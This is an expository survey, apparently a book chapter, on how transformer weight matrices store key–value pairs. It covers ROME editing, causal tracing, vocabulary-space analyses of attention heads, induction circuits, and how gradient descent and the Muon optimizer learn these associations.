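If an MLP's second matrix is a memory, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one pair. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, with a method called ROME. The key k is the vector of hidden-unit activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. An optimization finds a new value v that makes the model give the desired answer. To make the second matrix W return v for k, the method adds a single outer product:

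W′ = W + (v − Wk)gᵀ, with gᵀk = 1.

The output for another key q changes by (gᵀq)(v − Wk), so g determines how much the outputs for other keys change. The simplest choice of g is k divided by its squared length, but this changes the output for every key that is not orthogonal to k. ROME instead takes g proportional to C⁻¹k, where C is the average of qqᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This minimizes the average squared change in the outputs for those activations.

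The two overlapping keys used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), show the difference. The simple choice for editing the second key's output is g = (0.6, 0.8), but this also changes the first key's output by 0.6 of the intended amount. Using g = (0, 1.25) makes the full change to the second key's output and leaves the first key's output unchanged. If ordinary text consists almost entirely of the first key, then C⁻¹k for the second key k points nearly in the direction of (0, 1.25).

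Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original state at one place at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, did much to restore the correct answer. They concluded that these layers store the fact, and ROME's success there seemed to confirm this.

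Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For many facts, they compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. Edit success depended on the layer, but the tracing results did not help in choosing one.

This result makes sense because the residual stream adds layer outputs together before the final scores, so a new pair in one layer can outweigh an old pair in another. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a pair the rest of the model will use, but not that the original fact was there. The objection of Hase and colleagues therefore counts against using edits as evidence of location, though W can still be interpreted as a writable memory.

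Garcia and colleagues avoided having to locate facts by storing them all in one frozen MLP. They trained a one-layer transformer containing this MLP on facts about books and their authors, then replaced the MLP with one that stored a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure that combines correct edits, unchanged other facts and robustness to rephrasing. AlphaEdit, the strongest existing editing method they tested, scored 0.550. However, replacing the MLP requires a complete list of the facts it should store, and nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model.

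### Removing the generic answer

Removing part of a matrix can also change which answer scores highest. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on an induction task with noise. In each sequence, a trigger token is followed half the time by the correct token, which varies between sequences, and half the time by a noise token that is always the same.

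The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time, matching the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second-layer MLP, the model predicted the correct token with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the pair "trigger, then noise", while the attention head found the correct token in the context. In a simplified model with a linear feed-forward layer, the first training steps store this pair as the outer product of the noise token's output embedding and the trigger's embedding. The MLP and the attention head add to the same scores, so removing one leaves the other's contribution in place.

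In language models, the counterpart of the noise token is a common word such as "the" after "in". Chen and colleagues reduced its influence with LASER, a method from Sharma and colleagues (2023) that replaces a weight matrix by a low-rank approximation. The method computes the singular value decomposition and discards the components with the smallest singular values. Applied to MLP weights in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, it changed the predictions after "Madrid is located in" as follows:

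| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |

The full model also named Spain a few words later, but it wrote "the north of Spain", although Madrid lies near the centre. Truncation weakened a tendency tied to the last word, so the association with Madrid became visible in the next token. A more specific prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", also produced "Spain" without any change to the weights.

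It is less clear why the generic association should sit in the small components. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified linear memory with two input tokens, which represents the value matrix of a model without MLP layers. In this memory, the smaller singular component holds the noise, and removing it leaves nearly perfect predictions. The theorem doesn't cover Pythia's MLP weights.

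Truncation also removes whatever else the small components store. Chen and colleagues tested three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, truncation improved accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for Phi-3 and by 1.4 and 1.0 points for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. With eight examples, the standard setting, truncation lowered accuracy for all three models by 0.4 to 2.7 points. A longer prompt may already discourage generic continuations, so truncation would help less and the loss of other stored pairs would matter more.

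## How far trained weights match the stored-pair description

The stored-pair description can fail in several ways. A wrong value may outscore the listed one for many keys, which lowers recall. Each listed value may score highest for its key, but the matrix may also give large scores to unlisted pairs. Or the matrix may contain the listed pairs without the model's predictions depending on them, which only an intervention on the model can reveal. High task accuracy does not rule out any of these failures, because a model could solve the task with other pairs.

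### Small models trained on induction

Bietti and colleagues obtained accuracies of 95% or more with an ordinary two-layer transformer that included MLP layers, and their evidence about that model's mechanism consists of attention maps. They measured recall in their simplified model, which has frozen random embeddings. When they trained that simplified model only to predict successors, its matrices learned the listed pairs and its accuracy became nearly perfect.

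High recall in one matrix doesn't guarantee good predictions. The second head's output matrix learned the correct pairs even when it was the only matrix trained, but accuracy stayed poor because attention was spread almost evenly over the context. Recall of the second-layer query-key matrix is an easier test when the triggers are fixed, since it covers only those triggers rather than the whole alphabet.

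Bietti and colleagues then plotted the scores of all possible pairs for three trained matrices, with the listed pairs on the diagonal. The diagonal dominates in each plot. It is weaker for late positions in the first-layer query-key matrix and, as noted earlier, for rare triggers in the second-layer one, but it is nearly uniform in the output matrix.

Differences in the training data can explain all three patterns. A trigger usually first appears early in a sequence, so the previous-token head is of little use at late positions. Bietti and colleagues drew the successors uniformly, so the output matrix used every character equally often. When they instead drew successors from ordinary character-pair frequencies, the second-layer query-key and output matrices fitted their lists less well, while the first-layer matrix fitted about as well as before. The construction therefore has the right pairs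 but not the right strengths. The strengths depend on how much the training data uses each pair, and recall doesn't measure them.

A matrix that stored exactly the listed pairs would still give unlisted pairs nonzero scores. For a plain sum of 65 random pairs at d = 128, overlaps between the vectors give unlisted pairs scores with a typical size of 0.14, compared with 1 for listed pairs. Scores for unlisted pairs would have to be well above that level to count as evidence against the description, and neither recall nor a dominant diagonal shows whether they are.

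The feed-forward matrix probably stores something outside its list of pairs. Its input contains the output of the induction head as well as the current token. Bietti and colleagues suggest that, with random triggers, the matrix learns to use the induction head's output to select between the successor seen in the context and the usual next character. That would explain why its fit to the bigram frequencies became slightly worse late in training.

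### Trained embeddings and several heads

The simplified model freezes its embeddings at random values, so their near-orthogonality is assumed rather than learned. To check how much depends on this assumption, Bietti and colleagues trained a version with learned embeddings, a two-layer ReLU MLP in place of the linear feed-forward matrix, and layer normalization before each block. They computed recall using the embeddings' current values throughout training. Loss, accuracy and recall behaved much as in the simplified model.

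This result shows that the pairs don't appear only because the embeddings are fixed. It is weaker evidence about crowded embeddings, because 65 characters fit easily into 128 dimensions without any need for overlap.

Muşat and colleagues also trained the embeddings of their two-layer attention-only model. The first layer showed the previous-position pattern, and each of the two later steps had a single dominant diagonal. The second layer matched the current token with the copy that the first head had written, and the final layer turned the token retrieved by the second head into a prediction. Because their tables include the vectors that the heads write, they also cover combinations that the stored-pair description doesn't list, and the scores for these were small apart from some noise.

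They also tested whether these three patterns are sufficient. They used a minimal version of the task, in which each item and label is a fresh random vector, and proved that training from zero weights can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. After training, the three that correspond to the steps of induction were the largest. When they retrained the model with the other 16 held at zero, the loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner. This is stronger evidence than a plot, although the minimal architecture keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates, which removes most of the interference that a real residual stream would have.

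The fit is harder to test when a layer has several heads. Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer. One first-layer head accounted for most of the previous-token attention, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior. When heads share a behavior like this, low recall in one of them is weak evidence against the stored-pair description, because each head may match only some of the triggers while the layer as a whole matches all of them. Adding the heads' query-key matrices doesn't solve the problem, because each head applies its own softmax. Their output-value matrices can be added only for heads that attend to the same positions.

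### Weights predicted from word statistics

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, compared trained weights with formulas instead of a hand-written list. The formulas combine statistics of the training text, such as how often one word directly follows another and which words tend to appear earlier in the same passage. The formulas describe the weights early in training, and the question here is how long they remain accurate.

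The test model has three attention layers, no MLPs and a vocabulary of the 3,000 most frequent words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each word has its own coordinate, so the embeddings are exactly orthogonal and each entry of a weight matrix is the strength of one pair. The predicted pairs are often recognizable. The statistics on following words pair "red" with words such as "truck" and "balloon", and the statistics on context pair "fish" with words such as "pond" and "lake".

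After 30 passes through the data, every weight matrix had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with its prediction, and after 100 passes all were still above 0.7. Unrelated matrices of this size would have a cosine close to zero. At a cosine of 0.7, the prediction accounts for about half of the sum of the squared weights, and the rest consists of strengths that the formulas don't predict. The model was also still weak at that point. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210.

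Im and colleagues could not read word pairs directly from the weights of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLPs and many heads, so they fed in each token by itself, recorded its state at every layer, and used those states to turn each layer's average query-key matrix into a table of token pairs. They compared the covariance matrix of this table with that of the prediction. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer except the first. Later, the weights diverged from the prediction, first in the earlier layers, and individual heads specialized, soonest in the middle layers.

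This comparison is much less direct than the one in the small model. Averaging over heads can hide what each head stores. The cosine between two covariance matrices is also never negative, so a moderately high value is weaker evidence of a match than it would be for the weights themselves. The later drift is evidence against the particular word statistics in the formulas, but the trained heads could still store other pairs.

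### Token pairs in the heads of language models

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the vocabulary tables of Elhage and colleagues to full language models. For GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, they scored every pair of tokens under both matrices of each head and listed the 50 highest-scoring pairs. The lists they present include heads whose top pairs involve parts of words, gender, geography, spelling and various topics. But they chose those heads by hand, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

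Two of their other experiments support using token coordinates. The first compared pairs of BERT transformer models trained from different random starting points. After conversion to token coordinates, the weights of each layer in one model resembled those of the same layer in the other. Without the conversion, the match looked random. The second trained GPT-2 further to classify film reviews and examined how its weights changed. Changes in the query, key and value matrices and in the MLP keys often pointed to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Changes in the attention output matrices and the MLP values didn't, which is surprising because those weights write to the residual stream.

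The method in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) made it possible to count how many pairs from a predefined list a head's output-value matrix retrieves. The lists cover 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals. In the GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia models, a pair counts as retrieved if the second token is among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the first, except for copying, where it has to rank first. The top-ten criterion is looser than requiring first place, but the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the chance of meeting it at random is about 0.02%.

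The results for Pythia-12B vary greatly between relations:

| Relation | Example | Pairs tested | Recall of the best head | Heads with recall of at least 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to next year | 1728 → 1729 | 147 | 100% | 22 |
| Country to capital | Chile → Santiago | 32 | 97% | 31 |
| Adjective to comparative | big → bigger | 44 | 95% | 28 |
| Word to first letter | bend → b | 237 | 75% | 13 |
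| Word to itself | say → say | 432 | 42% | 9 |
| Word to synonym | ill → sick | 142 | 35% | 7 |
| Word to homophone | steal → steel | 88 | 7% | 0 |

For the first three relations, the output-value matrix of a single head contains nearly the whole list. Copying fits the stored-pair description less well. The output matrix of an induction head should pair every token with itself, but in the best copying head in Pythia-12B, fewer than half of the words are their own top match. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason, since "water" and "Water" are separate tokens and either can outrank the other. Several heads may also share the copying, as in the four-head model.

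Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its recall reaches 15%. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed for at least one relation, as did 5 random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread. In the other five models, no random matrix passed. The heads' results are therefore not an artefact of similar embeddings. However, about four fifths of the heads in GPT-2 XL didn't pass for any relation on the list.

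Many of those heads may store pairs that belong to other relations. To look for them, Elhelo and Geva selected the 30 tokens on which each head acts most strongly, listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. Finding a pattern after seeing the scores is a weaker test than retrieving a list fixed in advance, so the 62% can't be compared with the 250 heads that passed the stricter test.

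Heads without a visible pattern may use positions or other vectors that a table of token embeddings leaves out. The method also covers only output-value matrices, so it can't test the query-key pairs of an induction head.

### Scores, strengths and the choice of vectors

Correlated embeddings make these tables harder to interpret. As the example with overlapping keys showed, a pair with a small strength can still have a high score because its vectors overlap with those of other pairs. Dar and colleagues derive a way to calculate strengths using an exact inverse of the embedding matrix, but in practice they use the matrix's transpose, which gives scores. They found that the few largest entries obtained with the exact inverse represented a vector poorly, so a short list of strengths would have been misleading too.

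The choice of which pairs to inspect matters at least as much. Tokens with long embeddings tend to fill the top of a list of raw scores, so Elhelo and Geva first look for tokens whose embeddings the matrix lengthens most in proportion to their original length. For heads in GPT-2 XL, only 1% of the pairs chosen by this method or by raw score were chosen by both, on average. Both selections come from the same matrix, so a readable list of top pairs can't be taken as a complete list of what the head stores.

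The choice of key vectors is also partly empirical. For most models, Elhelo and Geva passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer before applying the head, because later heads receive inputs closer to that layer's output. For Llama-3.1-70B, they got better results without this step. *Birth of a Transformer* could specify every key in advance because its embeddings were frozen and its circuit had only two layers.

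*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examines which tokens align best with the subspace that a head uses. The meanings of these tokens are partly interpretable, especially in middle and late layers, but the head's specific function remains hard to infer from them.

### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva tested whether the pairs in the weights predict what the heads do when the model runs. When heads in Llama-3.1-8B attended only to the word in question, recall computed from their weights had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 with recall computed from their outputs for most relations. With normal attention the correlation often stayed high, but for a word's last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

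They also set the outputs of the relevant heads to zero, up to 150 heads at a time in most models. In Pythia-12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of other heads at random left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the copying heads lowered copying accuracy only from 100% to 68%, which suggests that other heads can copy as well. In the Llama-3.1 models, the effects were often smaller, though they exceeded the random and control baselines for 9 of 11 relations.

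These experiments show that the heads with the right pairs matter for the task, but they don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because setting a head's output to zero removes all of the head's contribution. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from more than one category. In Pythia-12B, removing the heads for comparative adjectives also reduced accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%. A more precise test would subtract only the terms for one relation from the heads' output-value matrices.

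### Whether tokens are the right unit

A query-key matrix may store outer products whose keys and values are not tokens. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into low-rank components. In language models, they found components for semantic categories and for tracking which items in a prompt belong together (binding). A head gives a high attention score when features of the query and the key align within one of these components.

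Such a component is still an associative memory in the mathematical sense, but a list of token pairs describes it badly. If one outer product links a "country" direction to a "city" direction, then 20 countries and 20 cities produce 400 high scores in the vocabulary table. These scores look like 400 separate associations, but they all come from a single stored pair.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found a similar problem in induction. Many words consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies tokens should help predict the next token, while a head that copies the whole word should also raise the probability of the token after that, before the model has processed the next token.

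To separate the two kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues used prompts that repeat a random sequence followed by a multi-token name or phrase. They took the output of one head just before the repeated phrase and inserted it into a prompt whose first half had been replaced with other tokens. If the second token of the phrase became more likely, the head had probably carried information about the whole phrase. To test for token copying, they ended the sequence with random tokens and measured the effect on the first one. They applied these tests to every head in OLMo-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models.

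The two rankings of heads overlapped little. Concept-level heads, which copy whole words or names, were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token-level heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", the token-level heads in Llama-2-7B attended to its first token, while the concept-level heads attended to its last. Some heads did both. As a check, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that promote the second of several random tokens, and found effects at most a third as large as those for real phrases. The concept-level heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

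Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages separated the two functions in most models. Without its concept-level heads, Llama-2-7B became worse at translating a list of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy the list exactly. Without its token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense tokens, though it still copied English words. With 32 token-level heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Removing token-level heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was generally weaker for single-token words, so token-level heads may also contribute to tasks that depend on meaning.

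The token-level heads fit the stored-pair account of induction reasonably well. For a concept-level head, the key has to be a vector that earlier layers build from several tokens, and a table of single tokens has no row for a multi-token word such as "windowpane". The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because Elhelo and Geva found that a head's recall on single-token names usually predicts its output for longer names about equally well. A possible explanation is that earlier layers represent long and short names similarly, so one stored pair can apply to both.

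## How training writes the pairs

A transformer learns which pairs to store through gradient descent, without being given a list of them. Each step changes every weight matrix in the direction that lowers the prediction error fastest. For a matrix that links embeddings, that direction is a sum of outer products, and the training data determine which of them grow.

### The gradient as a sum of outer products

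Suppose W predicts the next token from the current token z alone. The score of token k is w_U(k)ᵀW w_E(z), and the softmax turns the scores into predicted probabilities p̂(k|z). The loss is the cross-entropy −log p̂(y|z), where y is the actual next token.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of k is p̂(k|z) − 1 if k is the right token and p̂(k|z) if it isn't. The derivative of the score with respect to W is w_U(k)w_E(z)ᵀ, because the score is linear in W. Multiplying the two and averaging over the data gives the gradient that Bietti and colleagues derive:

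∇L(W) = Σ_z Σ_k p(z) (p̂(k|z) − p(k|z)) w_U(k) w_E(z)ᵀ.

Gradient descent subtracts η times this matrix, where η is the step size. The pair linking z to k therefore gains strength when the predicted probability of k after z is too low, and loses strength when it is too high. For example, suppose that "u" always follows "q" in a 65-character alphabet and that W starts at zero, so every prediction is 1/65. The first step adds 0.985 ηp(q) to the pair "q, then u" and subtracts 0.015 ηp(q) from each of the other 64 pairs with "q" as the key.

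The loss is convex in W, so gradient descent with a suitable step size gets close to the minimum. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the predicted probabilities at the minimum match the true ones. This assumes fixed embeddings. If the embeddings are trained too, the keys and values change while W is being trained to connect them.

### Inputs that contain irrelevant vectors

When the input x is a sum of several vectors, as it usually is inside a transformer, the gradient takes the form

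∇L(W) = Σ_k p(k) w_U(k) (μ̂_k − μ_k)ᵀ.

Here p(k) is the overall frequency of answer k, and μ_k is the average input over the cases where k is the right answer. μ̂_k is an average over all inputs, each weighted by the model's probability for k divided by p(k). Anything equally common whether or not k is the answer appears in both averages and cancels.

Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with inputs x = w_E(y) + p_t, where y is the answer and p_t is the embedding of a random position that has nothing to do with it. All N answers are equally likely. The average input for answer k is w_E(k) plus the average position vector, and the average over all inputs is the mean token embedding plus the same average position vector. One step from W = 0 therefore gives

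W₁ = (η/N) Σ_k w_U(k) (w_E(k) − w̄_E)ᵀ,

where w̄_E is the mean token embedding. The position vectors have disappeared. If the embeddings are orthonormal, the correct answer scores about η/N and each wrong one about −η/N², so with 65 tokens the wrong scores are 64 times smaller. The matrix classifies almost perfectly after a single step.

The cancellation is exact only with unlimited data. If each average comes from 100 examples, every stored key also contains a leftover position vector of length about 0.1. Bietti and colleagues call the example highly idealized and leave the theory for finite data and finite width to later work.

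### Learning the induction circuit in three steps

The same cancellation can build the whole induction circuit. Bietti and colleagues show that in a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough, one on each trained attention matrix, starting with the matrix nearest the output.

The simplifications are severe. Each sequence contains one trigger, which occurs exactly twice, the second time at the last position T, and the loss counts only the prediction made there. Triggers, successors and ordinary tokens are all drawn uniformly from N tokens. The gradients are averages over unlimited data, the trained matrices start at zero, and there is no feed-forward layer. For the two query-key steps, Bietti and colleagues also remove some of the vectors from the queries, keys and values, and for the last step they replace the second softmax with a linear approximation.

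Training first writes pairs into the second head's output matrix, W_O². The head's query-key matrix is zero at this point, so the head attends equally to every position and outputs an average over the whole sequence. This average contains no information about order, but it does depend on which tokens appear. When the answer is k, the token k must already have appeared after the first trigger, so it is more common than usual, while other tokens are not. The head's average output when the answer is k therefore differs from its overall average mostly by (1/T)W_V²(w_E(k) − w̄_E), where W_V² is the head's frozen value matrix. One training step writes the correct pair for every token with a score of about η/(NT), compared with about η/(N²T) for wrong pairs.

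This step also writes some unwanted pairs. The first head is still averaging too, so it has copied a little of the answer to all later positions, and training makes W_O² respond to these copies. If the answer first appears halfway through the sequence, the unwanted score is about 0.7 times the wanted one. Bietti and colleagues expect later training to remove these pairs once attention focuses on the right tokens. At this stage the predictions are close to chance, because the average doesn't distinguish the answer from any other token.

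Next comes W_K², the second head's query-key matrix. At zero weights its change is the average over sequences of

(η/T) Σ_t g_t x_T (x_t − x̄)ᵀ.

Here x_T is the query state, x_t is the key state at position t, and x̄ is the average key state. The number g_t measures how much the prediction of the right answer would improve with more attention to position t. After the first step, g_t is large only at the answer token's position. The update therefore pairs the trigger's embedding, which is in the query state, with whatever distinguishes the key state at that position from the average.

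A faint copy of the trigger distinguishes the answer's position. The first head's uniform average gives the trigger a weight of 1/t at each position t from the trigger onwards. If the answer is halfway through a sequence of length T, this weight is 2/T at the answer, compared with an average of about 0.7/T over the whole sequence. Other tokens mostly cancel when the gradient averages over possible answers. Up to a common factor, the right pairs get scores of order 1/T, and the error is at most of order T/N.

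The proof guarantees that the signal exceeds this error only when N is much larger than T². For sequences of 256 tokens, that requires a vocabulary well above 65,000. The experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters, so the theorem doesn't cover the trained model, although it does explain where the signal comes from. Bietti and colleagues describe this part of the bound as crude and say that a finer argument could improve it.

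The first head's query-key matrix, W_K¹, learns last. Before it does, every position after the first trigger holds some of the trigger's copy, so the second head attends to all of them. The most likely prediction is the trigger itself, which is usually wrong. Attention would improve if the answer's position held more of the copy, and the gradient achieves this by pairing that position with the one before it. After one step, the score between position t and position t − 1 is proportional to

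(P(t − 1)/t) (1 − 1/t),

where P(t − 1) is the probability that the trigger first appears at position t − 1. Larger steps then make the attention in both heads as sharp as necessary.

### Freezing layers to test the order

The three-step result assumes the order in which the matrices learn. To test whether that order matters in training, Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices until iteration 300 and tracked each matrix's recall. The model had no feed-forward layer, and they trained it on batches of 512 new sequences with five random triggers per sequence. They computed the loss only on the tokens that followed each trigger from its second appearance onward.

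The query-key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix, W_O², had learned its pairs. This is because g_t in the formula for W_K² depends on what the output matrix does with each position, so a random output matrix makes g_t noise. W_O² doesn't depend on the query-key matrices learning first, since it learned its pairs even when it was the only matrix being trained.

The order was less strict between the two query-key matrices. W_K² learned more easily with W_K¹ frozen than W_K¹ did with W_K² frozen, as the theory predicts. But training them together seemed to work better than training either alone, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that improvements in one layer strengthen the signal for the other. The proof uses separate gradient steps, so it cannot capture this feedback.

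With the feed-forward layer restored and every layer training on all tokens, the loss on ordinary character pairs dropped within the early iterations, while the induction circuit took longer to form. The feed-forward layer receives the current token's embedding directly, and that embedding strongly predicts the next character, whereas the attention output is mostly noise at first. Recall in W_O² also rose early, but predictions from context improved only slightly until recall in the query-key matrices rose too.

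### How the training data affect learning

Bietti and colleagues found that the induction circuit learned more slowly when sequences had fewer triggers, when fixed triggers were rarer, and when triggers were random instead of fixed. The recall curves suggest different causes. Fewer or rarer triggers mean fewer successors to learn from, and W_O² learned slowly in those runs. With random triggers, the query-key matrices were the slow part, as expected from the longer list for W_K².

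The "rare" triggers were still the sixth to tenth most common characters, so the effect appeared even with triggers that were far from unusual in the text.

Models trained on successors drawn from ordinary character-pair frequencies became less accurate when tested on uniformly random successors. Models trained on uniform successors did well on both kinds of successors and needed little additional training. This fits the gradient formula, in which the gradient strengthens a token's pair in W_O² only when that token is an answer. If "z" almost never follows a trigger in training, the head gets little training in outputting it.

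### Pairs for late positions

The score between neighbouring positions contains a factor of 1/t because the first head's attention is uniform at the start of training. At position t the head divides its attention among t positions, so a change in any one score has an effect of order 1/t. Position 200 therefore gets a tenth of the update that position 20 gets, even if the trigger is equally likely to appear before either.

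Triggers also tend to appear early in a sequence. A character that makes up 1/65 of the text first occurs at position 20 about 16 times as often as at position 200. Together the two effects make the update for position 20 about 160 times larger than the update for position 200. In the freezing experiment, W_K¹ did store the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than the pairs for later positions.

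Wang and Sato trained models with absolute and with relative positions on sequences of 256 tokens. With absolute positions, the first-layer query-key matrix failed to store most of the pairs beyond position 128. With relative positions, it stored over 90% of its pairs, and the first head attended to the preceding token at every position.

The same three-step analysis explains the difference. With relative positions, every occurrence of a trigger contributes to the same kind of pair, between the "one step back" vector r₋₁ and a token's embedding. The updates from different positions add up, and what the model learns early in a sequence also works late in it. The resulting strength is the same for every token and doesn't depend on t.

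The two recall figures measure different lists, one with an entry for each token and one with an entry for each position. Still, if a trigger first appears after position 128, the model with absolute positions can't connect it to its successor, and the prediction fails. Wang and Sato concede that such sequences are contrived. The 1/t factor also describes only the first step from zero weights, so by itself it implies that late positions are learned slowly, not that the failure is permanent. With relative positions, as noted earlier, the first head no longer works for tokens outside the training distribution.

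### Common and rare pairs under gradient descent

The gradient for every pair contains the frequency p(z) of its key, so the model learns pairs with common keys faster. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect for K facts with exactly orthogonal embeddings. Under gradient descent, the loss on fact j after t steps is about 1/(p_j t), where p_j is the fact's frequency. A fact 100 times rarer than another needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

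The strengths end up less unequal than the frequencies. When the loss is small, it is roughly the sum of e^(−gap) over the wrong answers, where the gap is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. By this formula, a fact that is 100 times more common ends up with a gap that is larger by only log 100, or about 4.6. The first training step makes strengths proportional to frequency, which is why the matrix can store so few pairs at that point. Later steps make the strengths more equal, because a fact that the model already predicts well contributes little to the gradient.

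Overlapping keys complicate this. According to Wang and Sato, Cabannes, Simsek and Bietti (2024) treat the learning of a linear memory as a system of particles. The gradient formula already shows the main difficulty in a case with two keys. Suppose they have an overlap of 0.6, as in the earlier example, with orthonormal values and frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3. In the first step from zero, the correct value's lead for the common key changes by

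η(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.52η,

and for the rare key by

η(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7) = −0.12η.

The update for the common key also affects the rare key, so training at first pushes the rare key toward the wrong answer. The rare key's lead begins to rise only once the error on the common key has fallen below about 0.71 times the error on the rare key.

Layer normalization may reduce the imbalance. Bietti and colleagues show that normalizing the output Wx removes the gradient's component along Wx. Once a pair is stored, further examples of it barely strengthen it, which should bring common and rare pairs closer in strength. They offer this as a plausible effect and don't measure it.

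### The Muon optimizer

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the update itself. It keeps a running sum of past gradients, in which older ones count for less, and computes the singular value decomposition of that sum, B = USVᵀ. It then sets every nonzero singular value to one and updates the weights with the result:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

In practice, a few matrix multiplications (Newton–Schulz iterations) approximate UVᵀ without a full decomposition.

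The connection to stored pairs is simplest when the keys u_i and the values v_i are orthonormal. The first gradient descent update is then roughly Σ p_i v_i u_iᵀ, where p_i is the frequency of pair i. This is already a singular value decomposition, with the frequencies as singular values. Muon sets the singular values to one, which leaves Σ v_i u_iᵀ. If two facts have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, gradient descent stores them with strengths in a ratio of nine to one, while Muon stores them with equal strength.

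In the setting of Li and colleagues, Muon's loss falls like Ke^(−t) for every fact, common or rare, at a step size of one. Once the loss is small, reducing it by another factor of ten takes gradient descent ten times as many steps in total, but takes Muon only about 2.3 more steps. Part of this advantage is unrelated to rare facts and arises because Muon's steps keep their size while ordinary gradients shrink towards zero. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also ran gradient descent with its update rescaled to a fixed length. This was faster than ordinary gradient descent but slower and less even than Muon.

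Noisy labels remove Muon's exponential advantage over gradient descent. With noisy labels, fixed-size steps eventually oscillate around the best solution, so the step size has to be smaller when the planned number of steps T is larger. For groups of facts whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent β, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at best as T^(−(1−1/β)) under gradient descent and at least as fast as T^(−2) under Muon, apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 2, taking ten times as many steps shrinks this gap by a factor of at most about 3 under gradient descent and at least about 100 under Muon.

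### More pairs than dimensions

Kim and colleagues studied Muon with random Gaussian embeddings instead of orthogonal ones, so that a matrix can hold more than d pairs. In their setup, the i-th most common pair has frequency proportional to i^(−β). Because the embeddings are not orthogonal, the pairs share singular directions, and Muon cannot simply give each pair the same strength.

It still helps, for a reason that takes three estimates. Most singular values of the first gradient are of order d^(−β) or smaller, and raising them to one amplifies weak signals by a factor of about d^β. Pair i then has a score of about i^(−β)d^β. Interference from the other pairs is of order 1/√d. The pair stands out when its score is larger than that, which gives

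i < d^(1 + 1/(2β)).

One step of Muon recovers d times as many pairs as one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For β = 2 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, Muon retrieves about 5,600 pairs after one step and SGD about six. Both are far below the limit of order d², but Muon's total is above d. Experiments with 100,000 pairs and several values of d and β gave exponents consistent with the theory.

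Muon's advantage over SGD depends on large batches. A step can't store pairs that its batch doesn't contain, so with B examples either method recovers at most about B^(1/β) pairs. SGD stops benefiting from larger batches at about √d examples, or 32 for d = 1,000. Muon continues to benefit up to about d^(β+1/2) examples, or around 30 million for the same d and β = 2. In an experiment with β = 1.5, the two methods performed alike up to batches of about 100 examples, and SGD levelled off beyond that.

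Over several steps, SGD catches up. For β = 2 and unlimited batches, the formulas of Kim and colleagues give the following numbers of recovered pairs:

| Steps | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^0.25 | d^1.25 |
| 2 | d^0.50 | d^1.44 |
| 3 | d^0.75 | d^1.58 |
| 4 | d^1.00 | d^1.68 |
| 5 | d^1.25 | d^1.76 |
| 6 | d^1.44 | d^1.82 |

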